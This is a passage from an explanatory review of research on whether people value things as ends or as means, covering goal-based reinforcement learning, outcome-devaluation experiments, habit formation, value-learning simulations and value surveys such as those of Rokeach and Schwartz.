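The best estimate of ω for these people was 0.56, which gives slightly more weight to reaching the goal than to the points. A rival explanation is that the brain rescales each outcome to fit the range of outcomes available at the time. Across seven data sets, the model with goals explained people's choices as well as or better than this rival.

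### What learning from a goal costs

In *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) then asked why people learn less well from adopted goals than from points. Student volunteers at Berkeley had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks of trials, the right key brought up "+1" and a wrong key "+0". In the others, each trial began with two abstract images, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and the right key brought up the goal image. The students also pressed a separate key to "collect" each point or goal image, so the researchers could measure how quickly and accurately the students recognised success.

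The first experiment's analysis included 54 students, and each block had one to four pairs of goal and nongoal images. The students learned less well from even one goal image than from points, and their learning got worse as the number of goal images rose. Yet they had only one pair to remember on any trial, and they collected goal images about as accurately as points. Molinaro and Collins concluded that the students were keeping the whole set of goals in working memory, the limited store for information in current use, which left less room for learning the keys. But it was also possible that the students were confusing the images with one another.

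The second experiment, with 51 students, kept the number of images the same. Each block used eight simple figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in, and four of the eight were goals. In some blocks a single feature identified the goals; for example, all the filled figures were goals. In other blocks the students had to consider all three features. They learned the keys better when one feature was enough, even though they saw each goal equally often in both kinds of block.

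The students' accuracy in collecting the goal figures also differed between the two kinds of block, so some of the difference in learning might come from failing to recognise success. Molinaro and Collins reply that students with a bigger gap in recognition did not have a reliably bigger gap in learning. This makes that explanation less likely, but a sample of 51 could easily miss a modest connection.

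In further experiments, when the goal image stayed the same throughout, students learned slowly at first but eventually did about as well as with points. They had no preference between the goal and nongoal images at the beginning, but liked the goal image more by the end. Repetition alone did not help when there were too many goals to keep in mind. Learning also suffered when the same image was a goal on some trials and a nongoal on others.

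Molinaro and Collins propose that people start by holding a new goal in working memory and checking each result against it. If they pursue the same few goals for long enough, or goals with something in common, they compress them into a simple rule, such as "all goal images are purple". They then store the rule in long-term memory and can apply it with little effort. In the same way, a chess beginner might memorise particular winning positions and later replace them with the rule of controlling the centre of the board.

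In support of this, students who collected goal images faster also tended to learn better. But better learning could have caused the faster collection, since someone who has learned the right key knows that a goal image is coming and can get ready to collect it. The researchers also acknowledge that they have no detailed model of how people form or store the rule.

They connect the proposal to value capture, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for letting a simple measure, often a number, replace a richer value. Suppose a woman buys a step counter to be healthy and get out more, but by winter she is pacing round her kitchen at eleven at night to reach ten thousand steps. If people find compressed goals easier to use, as the experiments suggest, that would help explain the appeal of the step count.

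The experiments don't show that people will give up a richer value to get a simpler one. In the blocks with an easy rule, the rule was exactly right because every filled figure was a goal. But counting steps leaves out most of what the woman wanted. Molinaro and Collins would like to see someone test whether people make predictable mistakes when their rule leaves something out.

### Where the goals come from

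The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx raised a regress problem for this view in a talk. Nobody is born wanting to prove a theorem in number theory, so mathematicians must acquire that goal, presumably by learning. But learning requires some standard by which one result counts as better than another, and de Font-Reaulx (2026) points out in *Evidentialism about Reward* that goals were supposed to supply that standard. If people select a new goal because it serves an older one, we still need to explain how they acquired the older one. The regress resembles Aristotle's chain of ends, but it concerns how a mind could acquire its ends rather than whether it has good reasons for them.

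Juechems and Summerfield had themselves noticed that the explanation is circular if people choose goals for the reward they will bring and reward is progress towards a goal. They suggested that simple needs lead to simple goals, which require more complex ones, and that other goals come from friends and advertising. But they admitted that they did not know how people set their goals.

One solution is to treat innate values as the foundation for other values. *The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) divides values into three levels. Basic values are experiences that feel good or bad by nature, such as eating, pain and the admiration of others. Contextual values are things that lead to those experiences in a particular setting. Ultimate values are general aims that a person pursues in every setting.

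Rigoli imagines Alexander the Great choosing between a life of conquest, a life of philosophy and a life of luxury. On the battlefield, conquest means charging the enemy, which has a 0.9 chance of being rewarding, while the other two lives mean running away, which has a 0.2 chance. In the palace, luxury is the best choice, because drinking has a 0.6 chance of being rewarding and rallying the nobles for war has only a 0.4 chance. Alexander also considers how often he expects to be in each place and how attractive each life seemed beforehand. He then supposes that his life turns out to be rewarding and infers which aim is most likely given that outcome. Conquest has a probability of 0.7, luxury 0.2 and philosophy 0.1.

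From then on, Alexander pursues conquest everywhere, including in the palace, where drinking would serve his basic values better. Rigoli thinks people do this because following one aim is much simpler than working out what is best in each new situation. The calculation is unconscious, so the aim just feels worth pursuing. In a later version of the model, strong reminders of the palace can still lead him to choose luxury, which brings the model closer to shard theory.

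This stops the regress, but it doesn't establish that conquest has become an end. A driver who wears a seat belt even to move the car across an empty yard is following a rule that is useful on the whole, and doesn't want to wear the belt for its own sake. Alexander's aim could be a similar rule. To find out, we would have to know whether he would keep it after learning that conquest no longer served his basic values in any situation. Rigoli does mention people who accept enormous losses for their ethical values, and they seem to be doing more than following a useful rule.

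Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, stops the regress with a general standard for choosing goals. Any such standard has to explain why people who can set their own goals don't just choose easy ones. If reaching any goal is rewarding, a person could adopt the goal of sitting in a chair and be rewarded all day.

Gershman's answer is that people choose goals from which they expect positive prediction errors, meaning that they expect to do better than their current estimates. When a person is deciding what to pursue, the attraction of a goal is:

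expected prediction error = the goal's actual value to the person − the value they currently estimate

Suppose solving a puzzle is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. A child who thinks she has a 30% chance of solving it, but would solve it 70% of the time, has an expected prediction error of 0.4. The error is 0 for a puzzle she has mastered or rightly thinks is impossible, so she chooses the puzzle in between. That puzzle loses its attraction once she can solve it reliably, and sitting in a chair never attracts her because she already expects to succeed.

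To choose this way, the child must expect to be surprised. This sounds contradictory, because if she knew that her estimate was 0.4 too low, she could just correct it. Gershman's mathematics relies on the estimate staying fixed, or changing slowly, while she chooses. In practice, she might expect to be surprised if she had noticed that she usually gets better at puzzles like this one.

Gershman finds support in experiments on children's play. Researchers asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall where some pencils were within easy reach and others required a jump. Most took an easy one. When the researchers suggested making a game of it, the children tended to choose pencils they had to jump for. Jumping would teach them more about what they could do, as Gershman's theory requires, but it may also just be more fun. He leaves tests of whether the theory can predict people's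 goals to future work, and he has not yet turned it into a practical algorithm.

The theory fits goals like solving puzzles and climbing mountains better than it fits love. A father doesn't lose interest in his daughter's happiness once he can reliably bring it about. Gershman has a version that gives some weight to a goal's value as well as to surprise, and under it the father would keep caring. But it would not explain why he has this goal rather than another, because the formula takes the value of reaching any goal as given.

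### Goals from other people

Children could also get their goals from the people who raise them. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated a learner that moves around a small grid. It receives a small penalty for each step forward, and a caregiver rewards it whenever it reaches a green square. Halfway through the simulation, the caregiver leaves. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stops going to the square, because it is still penalized for moving forward and no longer gets a reward for arriving.

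Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another learner a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's approval. After the caregiver left, these predictions replaced the missing reward, and the learner kept reaching the square as often as if the caregiver had stayed. It could even keep improving in grids with more obstacles than it had encountered before. But when the second network had only a twelfth of the usual training, the learner moved in loops that increased its internal reward and reached the square less often.

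In another simulation, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second player reached the square. To earn the reward, the learner had to move a boulder out of that player's way. The learner kept helping after the caregiver had gone. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a real parent might well give praise as soon as the boulder moved. A simple learner would then conclude that moving boulders was the goal, so the timing of the praise would have turned a means into an end.

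Shard theory lacks an account of learned reinforcers, and the simulation helps by specifying how approval could produce a new source of reward. It gives less support to the idea that deciding on a goal is enough to make it rewarding, since the learner's internal reward came from many pairings with approval. That reward persisted because the researchers programmed the learner to use its own predictions when the caregiver was absent, and nothing corrected those predictions afterwards. The simulation shows that such a mechanism would work, but it doesn't show that children have one.

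People might also acquire an end by watching someone else pursue it. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, draws on a 1961 experiment by the psychologist Albert Bandura. Children who had seen a person attack a doll were later more likely to attack it themselves, though nobody had rewarded that person. Rigoli thinks the children might have inferred that damaging the doll was worth doing and made it an end of their own. They may instead have been copying movements automatically or trying to bond with the person they had watched.

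The evidence for this is thin. In a related study, reading about someone trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they were already interested in it. As Rigoli acknowledges, the reading seems to have activated an existing want rather than created a new one.

Learning goals from others also moves the regress back a step without ending it. Parents got their goals from somewhere, and a child has to care about approval before approval can teach them anything. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner simply assume that their learner cares about approval.

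A defender could also deny that people need any standard for taking up a goal. Juechems and Summerfield suspect that the process is partly arbitrary, and Gershman mentions a man who holds the record for most pubs visited, at 46,495. A goal like that might begin with a joke or a dare. The regress objection depends on the assumption that people acquire goals through learning that aims at improvement, but a goal can have a cause without being an improvement on anything. This reply is plausible for pub visits but less satisfying for careers and moral causes, because people usually take up ones that suit them, and chance would not explain that.

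All the other replies rely on something that people don't adopt, such as innate needs, a taste for progress or a wish for approval. So the objection defeats the claim that goals are the source of all reward. Some adopted goals could still be ends, because the origin of a want doesn't determine whether it still depends on anything else.

### Whether an adopted goal is an end

The experiments suggest that an adopted goal can act as a reward without being an end, so this view doesn't restore a clean split between goals as ends and the steps towards them as means. Rigoli points out that a volunteer who follows an experimenter's instructions may attach no value to the task itself, and may only want to feel capable, avoid boredom or impress the experimenter. The Berkeley students had even less reason to care about a purple pattern. In one of Molinaro and Collins's experiments, the goal image changed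 on every trial, and the students presumably stopped caring about each image as soon as the next one appeared. The images were means by the dependence test, but they still worked as rewards, because the students learned from them which keys to press.

This is a difficulty for Arpaly and Schroeder, who hold that wanting something for its own sake is treating it as a reward in learning. On a simple reading of their theory, the students intrinsically desired a series of abstract patterns, each for a few seconds. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that the students really wanted to do well, and only learned from the pattern when they had, as Juan learned from a smile that his partner approved. But then researchers could not tell from a reward signal in a brain scan which of the two the person wanted for its own sake.

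The same is true outside the laboratory. A student may want to become a lawyer because she loves the law or only to please her parents. In both cases, passing an exam brings her closer to her goal and would count as a reward. If her parents changed their minds, she would lose her reason to become a lawyer only if she had been trying to please them.

De Font-Reaulx also objects that a sophisticated goal like proving a theorem plays a very different role in the mind from something simple like calories. The experiments give him some support, since learning from a new goal takes up working memory in a way that learning from points does not. But the gap between the two narrowed when the goal stayed the same, and the brain responded to reaching a goal much as it does to familiar rewards, so the difference may be partly due to practice.

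He himself proposes that reward signals are evidence about how good things are, just as light on the retina is evidence about how far away things are. The mind uses this evidence to estimate a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and tries to get as much of it as possible. It also uses other evidence, so someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even without any new reward or punishment. Stimulating the reward circuits with an electrode would be like an optical illusion, which people can learn to disregard once they know its cause.

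De Font-Reaulx concludes that nothing has terminal or instrumental value "full stop", because every want is an estimate of the same quantity. That may be right about what the brain estimates, but the nurse's two wants would still differ, because only the estimate for the extra shifts should drop sharply if the shifts stopped paying.

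## Does a means keep its value when its end is gone?

Experimenters can test how closely a means depends on its end by making the end worthless and seeing whether people still want the means. The four views predict different results. Suppose a hospital announces that extra shifts will no longer earn a nurse anything. If ends and means are separate kinds of value, the nurse should stop wanting the shifts as soon as the announcement is understood. If the brain relies on learned reward predictions, the want should fade only after some unpaid shifts, as the tone's value did after the juice stopped. Shard theory predicts that the setting will matter, so the nurse might refuse extra shifts when planning the month at home but still feel inclined to accept one on the ward. If adopted goals act as rewards, finishing a shift should stop feeling like progress once it no longer brings the house any closer.

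All four predictions could be true of one person at different moments, since most researchers think the brain both plans and uses cached values. Experiments can still show which prevails under which conditions.

### Rats that press for food they no longer want

Psychologists call this kind of experiment outcome devaluation. In the standard version, which Adams and Dickinson developed in the early 1980s, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets worthless while the rat is away from the lever, by letting it eat its fill or by letting it eat some and then giving it an injection that causes nausea. Finally, the rat goes back to the lever and can press it freely, but no pellets arrive.

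Withholding the pellets is essential because a rat that received them would discover that pressing now brought something nasty, and would soon press less even if it relied on cached values. Without them, the rat has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad, which only a rat that plans can do.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that the results depend on how long the rats have trained. After moderate training, rats press the lever less if the pellets have become worthless, so their pressing depends on wanting the food. They go on pressing, however, if they have trained extensively. The usual interpretation is that the sight of the box and the lever now triggers the press directly, and the rat no longer presses to get food. Psychologists call this kind of action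 a habit.

Theories of how the brain switches between planning and cached values suggest why long training would have this effect. Planning takes time and effort, while cached values become accurate only after a lot of experience. One proposal is that the brain uses whichever method is less uncertain at the time, which favours cached values as experience grows. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, argue instead that the brain weighs the extra reward from planning against the effort. In their experiments, people planned more when more money was at stake, but only in a task where planning earned them more.

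Long training does not always produce habits, even in rats. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats received alcohol after every three presses on average. After at least 100 sessions, they still pressed much less if they had just drunk alcohol. The reward schedule may explain why they had not formed a habit. Rats form habits more readily when a reward becomes available only after an unpredictable wait, so pressing faster gains them little. When every few presses bring a reward, the rat has constant evidence that pressing produces it.

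### The search for the same effect in people

People do things that look like the rats' persistence. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss a professor who heads for the usual entrance to the office building despite knowing that builders have closed it. The professor notices the mistake and walks to another door. The route has become a habit, but reaching the office is still a goal, and the professor pursues it flexibly once the habit fails.

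Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported the first laboratory evidence that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. Volunteers pressed keys to earn chocolate sweets or corn chips. Sixteen trained for one day and 15 trained for three days. Each volunteer then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer appealing. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing, much as the rats had.

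De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits by long training, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students. Extra practice did not make the students more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist. The team found the same with loud noises instead of shocks, and with a computer task in which some rewards lost their value.

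The other two experiments repeated Tricomi's procedure as closely as possible. In New York, 64 people took part. Those who trained for one day pressed a key about 1,900 times on average, and those who trained for three days about 8,600 times. In the final test, the one-day group slowed down by 0.24 presses a second for the snack they were sick of and sped up by 0.42 for the other. The three-day group slowed down by 0.40 and sped up by 0.44. If anything, longer training had made people more responsive to the snack's value, although the difference between the groups was not reliable. A repeat in Amsterdam with 51 people did not reproduce the original effect either.

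Two later studies, by Pool and colleagues in several laboratories and by Gera and colleagues using brain scans, again found that three days of training had no more effect than one. But most of their volunteers hardly changed their pressing after eating their fill, however long they had trained. Both teams suggested that the task creates habits within a single day, so further training would have no visible effect.

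In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation, which is that many of those volunteers still wanted the food. Someone who is full of chocolate may keep pressing to earn more for later, or because there is nothing else to do. The team therefore replaced snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. After training, players saw a message saying that one of the two would now cost them money each time it appeared.

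Most of the 107 students stopped pressing for the costly item. A statistical analysis put 71 in a group that adjusted strongly and 36 in a group that adjusted less, though most of the second group still adjusted somewhat. The second group included 24 of the 55 students who had trained for one day but only 12 of the 52 who had trained for three. This is the opposite of what one would expect if training built habits. The students who adjusted least also tended to rate the costly item as less unpleasant, which suggests that some had misunderstood the message. When the team reanalysed the data from the two snack studies, volunteers whose liking for the food had fallen least were again somewhat more likely to keep pressing for it.

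These correlations were modest, about 0.2 to 0.3, so a failure to devalue the reward probably does not explain every case of persistence. But Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, found a similar pattern when they reviewed experiments in which a cue prompts people towards an action. Weak devaluation, such as letting people eat their fill, left the cue's effect intact, whereas making the reward completely worthless largely removed it.

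Researchers have also tried a test that keeps the reward's value the same but changes what the action does, so that pressing the key now prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test is no better at revealing habits in people.

One reason for all these failures may be that people form habits but override them when they have time. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) trained volunteers for four days to make particular movements in response to particular symbols, then changed which movement was correct. The old responses reappeared only when the volunteers had to respond within about half a second. Given more time, they followed the new rule.

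On this evidence, people who know that an end is worthless and have a moment to think usually drop the means, as a clean split between terminal and instrumental values would predict. But the means in these experiments were keys and pedals that people had used for a few days at most. Nobody has run a comparable test on something a person has pursued for thirty years, which would be hard to arrange.

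### When the body changes what something is worth

In the devaluation experiments, food counts as the end and pressing as the means. Two findings about how animals come to value food and salt complicate this division, and they support different conclusions.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that whenever a metal lever appeared, a liquid about as salty as the Dead Sea would go straight into their mouths, whatever they did. The rats learned to shrink away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed up to it and began to gnaw it before any salt arrived.

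A simple cached value cannot explain this, because the lever's stored value would still have been negative. Multiplying that value by the strength of the current need cannot explain it either, because a negative number multiplied by a positive one is still negative. The rats' brains must have recorded that the lever predicted salt, then recalculated the lever's value from the current state of the body.

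Other experiments had similar results. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, rats that had tasted salt mixed with something sour or bitter later sought out the sour or bitter taste by itself when they were short of salt. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a 2018 review by Berridge, relates such findings to the everyday experience of enjoying food more when hungry and warmth more when cold. Cues for these things seem to gain and lose their appeal in the same way.

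Experiments by Dickinson and Balleine suggest that needs such as hunger do not always fix the value of ends, and that means do not always take their value from the ends they currently serve. In one experiment, rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar kind of food pellet. The experimenters then withheld food from the rats and tested them at the lever without giving them any pellets. The hungry rats pressed no more than rats that were still full, unless they had previously eaten those pellets while hungry.

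The reverse was also true. Rats that learned to press while hungry did not slow down when they were full, unless they had already tried the pellets on a full stomach and found them less appealing. A rat can know that pressing brings pellets without knowing how good pellets are in its present state. It learns this by eating them, a process Dickinson and Balleine called incentive learning.

Even the value of food, which seems one of the clearest ends an animal could have, is therefore partly learned. This makes it harder to claim that only means have learned values. It also affects how to interpret the devaluation experiments, because an animal that keeps working for a worthless reward may be planning well with an old estimate of the reward's value rather than acting from habit. Homer did the same when he bought a Milky Way because he remembered loving them as a child.

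The usual way to reconcile the two findings is to distinguish attraction to a cue from planned action. The salt rats were approaching a lever that earned them nothing, and that attraction may respond directly to the body's needs. The rats in the incentive-learning experiments were working for a result, and they needed experience to estimate whether it was worth the work. However, *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* cites evidence that rats also work harder for salt the first time they are short of it, before they can learn how good it has become. Salt may be a special case, since a shortage of it is dangerous and evolution may have given rats an innate response.

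### Goals that outlast their rewards

Habits studied in the laboratory are usually simple movements, such as pressing a key. But people who exercise regularly might swim one day and run the next, and if the pool is closed they look for another. If reward can make a goal habitual, a person might keep finding new ways to pursue it long after the reason for it had gone, and the goal would then look very much like an end.

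Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, proposed that people often choose their goals by cached value and then plan how to reach them. Kool and colleagues illustrate this with a journalist who covers a different story every day. Getting interviews was a valuable goal yesterday and will be again today, so the journalist doesn't need to work out its value again. But interviewing a president requires a completely different plan from interviewing a dissident in hiding.

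To test the idea, Cushman and Morris gave people choices among four actions. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue screen, and actions 2 and 4 usually led to a red one. Occasionally an action led to a green screen instead, and this was equally likely for all four. Suppose someone chooses action 1, presumably to reach blue, but lands on green and wins money there. Next time, the choice is between actions 3 and 4.

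Someone who planned would ignore the win, because neither action is more likely than the other to lead to green. A cached value for action 1 would not affect the choice either, because action 1 is no longer available. Yet people became more likely to choose action 3, whose only similarity to action 1 is that it usually leads to blue. The money had apparently strengthened the goal of reaching blue, even though reaching blue had not produced the money.

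This is good evidence that past reward can influence which goals people choose, regardless of what they believe those goals will bring. It does not show that the goals had become ends in themselves. The blue screen mattered only because it might lead to money, and the experiment did not test whether people would still aim for it once the money stopped.

In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) paid people for correct answers and then stopped. They showed 86 people a cloud of moving shapes and signalled on each trial whether to judge the shapes' colour, form or direction of movement. For each person, the researchers chose one of these three rules at random and rewarded 85% of correct answers under it, compared with 15% under the other two. After six blocks of 96 trials and a six-minute break, everyone did another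 192 trials, knowing that these would earn nothing.

After the payments stopped, people still did better on the rule that had paid well. Their odds of answering correctly were about 15% higher than on the other rules, and their responses were almost 2% faster, a small but reliable advantage. If the rule had become a habit, it should also have interfered with the other rules, but the team found little sign of that. People were slightly slower on a rule when it alternated with the well-paid one, but only while the payments lasted. They also took no longer to switch away from the well-paid rule than to switch between the other two.

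A signal told these people which rule to follow on every trial, so the experiment measured how well they pursued a goal, not whether they would choose it. An employee may become especially good at a task that used to earn a bonus but never choose to do it once the bonus is gone. The study also followed participants for only a few minutes after the rewards ended.

*Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* provides better evidence of a persistent goal. On each trial, participants received instructions either to seek rewards or to avoid punishments. When the goal was to seek rewards, they often still avoided features that had previously led to punishment, though they knew these features were harmless on that trial. They were better at dropping the goal of seeking rewards. This may help explain why people often find a precaution hard to give up after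 the danger has passed.

### Habits that store no value

A person can also keep doing something without attaching any value to it, cached or otherwise. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues note that many researchers treat habits and cached values as the same thing. But a cached value reflects how much reward an action has brought, whereas a habit in the older sense is just a link between a situation and a response.

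In *Habits without Values* (2019), Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed that the link grows stronger whenever a person performs the action, whether or not anything good follows:

new strength = old strength + α × (1 − old strength)

If the person does something else in the same situation, the 1 in the formula becomes 0 and the link weakens. Reward does not appear in the formula. With α at 0.1, an action that starts with a strength of 0 reaches 0.65 after ten repetitions and 0.96 after thirty. The person first chooses the action for some reason, such as a reward, but later the link can keep the action going without that reason.

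Miller and colleagues' theory and the theory of cached values predict different outcomes when someone keeps acting and gets nothing. A cached value should fall a little each time. Under Miller and colleagues' theory, the habit should keep getting stronger because each repetition counts as practice, so disappointment alone will not weaken it, and the person has to do something different to break it.

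Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tested the theory with 220 people over several days. In most experiments people choose the better-paid option more often, so it is impossible to tell whether payment or repetition produced the habit. Nebe and colleagues varied the two separately. In later tests, options people had chosen often during training had an advantage that their value did not explain. The team also used a task with no rewards and concluded that habits may form without them.

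They then compared six laboratory measures of habit. The measures showed no sign of reflecting a single underlying process and did not match people's reports of how habitual they were in daily life. The word "habit" may therefore cover several processes, which would help explain why the experiments on long training have been so hard to reconcile.

### Chains of actions

Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, suggested another way a step can lose its connection with its end. Someone tying a shoelace decides to tie the shoe, then carries out a practised sequence of movements without weighing up each loop. The person values the whole sequence for its result, but the individual movements don't need values of their own.

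On this account, something in the situation would set off a sequence of movements that Byrnes had run many times, starting with reaching into his pocket. He would not have come to want the phone itself. Similarly, someone who has just heard about the chocolate shortage might still pick up the car keys on the way out, because picking them up is part of leaving the house. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a 2019 paper by Balleine and Dezfouli, describes supporting evidence that devaluation affected whole sequences of responses when it did not affect single responses.

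Dezfouli and Balleine thought sequences could explain away much of the evidence that people use cached values. Some of the best-known evidence comes from a two-step game. The player first chooses left or right. Left leads to a green screen 80% of the time and to a yellow screen otherwise, and right does the reverse. The player then makes a second choice, which may win money.

Suppose a player goes left, lands on yellow against the odds, and wins. A planner should now go right, because right usually leads to yellow. A player who relies on cached values should go left again, because going left came before a win. People do some of both. But Dezfouli and Balleine pointed out that a player might plan in whole sequences of moves. After winning with "left, then right", the player might repeat both moves without considering which screen came in between.

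Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, changed the game to separate these explanations. In the original, every win ended on the same screen, so a player could remember which sequence had won and ignore the path. In the new version, each outcome was a number of points between −5 and 5. This encouraged players to treat each path as leading to a separate place, so repeating a whole sequence could no longer produce the same pattern as a cached value. The players showed signs of using both sequences and cached values. So some steps towards a goal probably acquire value of their own, while others are only repeated as part of a routine.

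### Planning that stops early

Nobody can follow the consequences of a decision to the end of their life. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, proposed that people plan a few steps ahead and then use a cached value for everything that comes later, as strong chess players do. With two planned steps, and ignoring any discount for delay, the calculation is:

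value of an option = reward from step 1 + reward from step 2 + cached value of the situation after step 2

In a game with three steps, people's choices showed planning for the second step and cached values for the third. Under time pressure, they used cached values for both.

This mixture could make a means look like an end. For example, a woman may be deciding whether to take an evening course that would qualify her for a management job. The course would take 3 units of effort this year and bring her nothing next year, but the job has a cached value of 10, so the course seems worth 7. She formed that cached value when she was in debt and a manager's salary would have changed her life. She is no longer in debt, and she dislikes managing people. If she imagined an ordinary week in the job, she might find the job worth only 1 to her, which would make the course worth −2.

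Until she does, the job works like an end. She makes sensible plans to get it, looks for another course if the first one is full, and gives no further reason for wanting it. On this model, the last answer a person can give may just be the point where they stopped calculating, whereas Hume took it to be something desirable in itself. The same person might stop at a different point on another day, or when less tired, which fits Dewey's view that ends are temporary.

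The model still leaves some role for ends. The cached value must have had a source, and if the woman keeps asking what the job is for, she may reach something she would want no matter how far ahead she thought.

### Money and food in the brain scanner

Brain imaging may seem a more direct test of whether a learned reward has become an end, since researchers can compare the brain's responses to money and food. Sescousse and colleagues (2013), in *Processing of primary and secondary rewards*, combined 87 imaging studies of people who received money, food or erotic pictures. All three engaged a common set of regions, including the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain that is important for judging what things are worth. But money produced additional activity in the foremost part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, while food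 and erotic pictures produced a stronger response in the anterior insula, which receives signals from the body.

The overlap does not show that people want money for its own sake. The volunteers presumably had plans for their winnings, and their brains still responded to the money. Similarly, the abstract images worked as rewards for the Berkeley students without being ends.

The differences depend on a reward's origin, meaning whether people have to learn to value it or are born ready to enjoy it, and not on whether it is an end or a means. Food can be a means, as when a boxer eats only to reach the right weight for a fight, and money can be an end, as when a miser loves it for itself. A study that averages many people's responses to "food" and "money" would miss both cases.

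A more informative study would make the money worthless and see which responses remained. Researchers have done something similar in devaluation studies. According to de Wit and colleagues, imaging studies link activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to people's ability to adjust when a reward loses its value. People with stronger connections between that area and the caudate make fewer mistaken responses for worthless rewards, while people with stronger connections between the posterior putamen and the premotor cortex make more. *Habits and goals*, a review of this research, describes these as separate circuits for value-based choice and for habit.

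The relevant division in the brain therefore seems to be between two ways of controlling action, not between ends and means. A person can choose either an end or a means by thinking about its value, or pursue it out of habit.

### Telling a leftover habit from an end

A woman who changed jobs last week may drive towards her old office on Monday morning out of habit. She does not want to go there, and she turns round as soon as she notices. Her behaviour has outlasted its purpose, but she does not value it as a means or as an end. Persistence is evidence that someone values something as an end only if other explanations, such as habit, have been ruled out. These explanations make different predictions.

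| What keeps the person going | After the payoff stops | If the usual route is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A habit with no value | Continues until the person has done something else often enough | The person does not look for another route |
| A practised sequence | Runs on if something sets it off, but the person stops choosing it | The person notices and reconsiders |
| A cached value for an action | Fades as the action keeps bringing nothing | The person still feels drawn to that action |
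| An out-of-date value for a goal | Lasts until the person thinks further ahead or is disappointed | The person looks for another route |
| An end acquired along the way | Survives both reflection and experience | The person looks for another route |

The last two rows are the hardest to tell apart because in both the person pursues the goal intelligently. If a retired teacher who took the job for the salary gives free lessons at the library, and finds a church hall when the library closes, he is not acting out of mere habit. He might still be relying on an old estimate of how much teaching matters to him. To rule that out, one would have to know whether he continued after a year of unpaid lessons and after thinking hard about what he gets from them. Even then, he might be teaching for the company or because he enjoys it.

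Asking someone why they keep doing something may not settle whether they value it or do it from habit. People tend to infer from how often they do something that they intended to do it, so a person with a strong habit may sincerely report a value that plays no part in the habit.

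## What surveys and motivation experiments show about ends and means

People can be wrong about why they do things, but psychologists have studied values mainly by asking people about them. The best-known early questionnaire, which Milton Rokeach set out in 1973, uses the words "terminal" and "instrumental".

### Rokeach's two lists

Rokeach drew up two lists of 18 values each. His terminal values are desirable states of life, such as freedom, family security, wisdom and a world at peace. His instrumental values are desirable ways of behaving, such as being honest, polite, ambitious or clean. People rank each list separately by how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives. In a shorter version, *Rokeach Values Survey*, people pick five values from each list and rank only those.

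In 1978 Heath and Fogel found that the two categories lacked construct validity, meaning they saw no good evidence that the lists measured two different kinds of thing.

Shalom Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky studied which values tended to go together in people's answers. In their first samples, from Israel and Germany, they could still distinguish terminal from instrumental values, but they also found a grouping by motive, which proved more useful. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) reports that all 36 values could be sorted into seven or eight motivational types. Schwartz later found ten types that held up in most of 40 samples from 20 countries.

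These types mix values from Rokeach's two lists. Freedom and independence both belong to "self-direction", although Rokeach called freedom terminal and independence instrumental. National security and cleanliness both belong to "security". Schwartz at first drew heavily on Rokeach's lists, but by 1994 his own theory had superseded them (de Wet, 2022).

In that theory, values form a circle, like the colours on a colour wheel. Neighbouring values have similar motives and opposite ones tend to conflict, so someone who cares a lot about novelty usually cares less about tradition. Schwartz had said from the start that any way of dividing the circle was arbitrary. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided it into 19 values instead of ten, and answers from 6,059 people in ten countries largely supported the new arrangement.

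Rokeach's survey did not test whether people distinguish ends from means. His instrumental values are styles of conduct, which people can value for their own sake. A man may refuse to lie even when a lie would save him trouble and nobody would find out. Conversely, health is on the terminal list, yet many people want it partly so that they can work or play with their grandchildren. Respondents report how important each value is to them, but not why. The failure of Rokeach's categories shows that states of life and ways of behaving are not two separate psychological kinds, but it provides little evidence about whether people want some things only for what they lead to.

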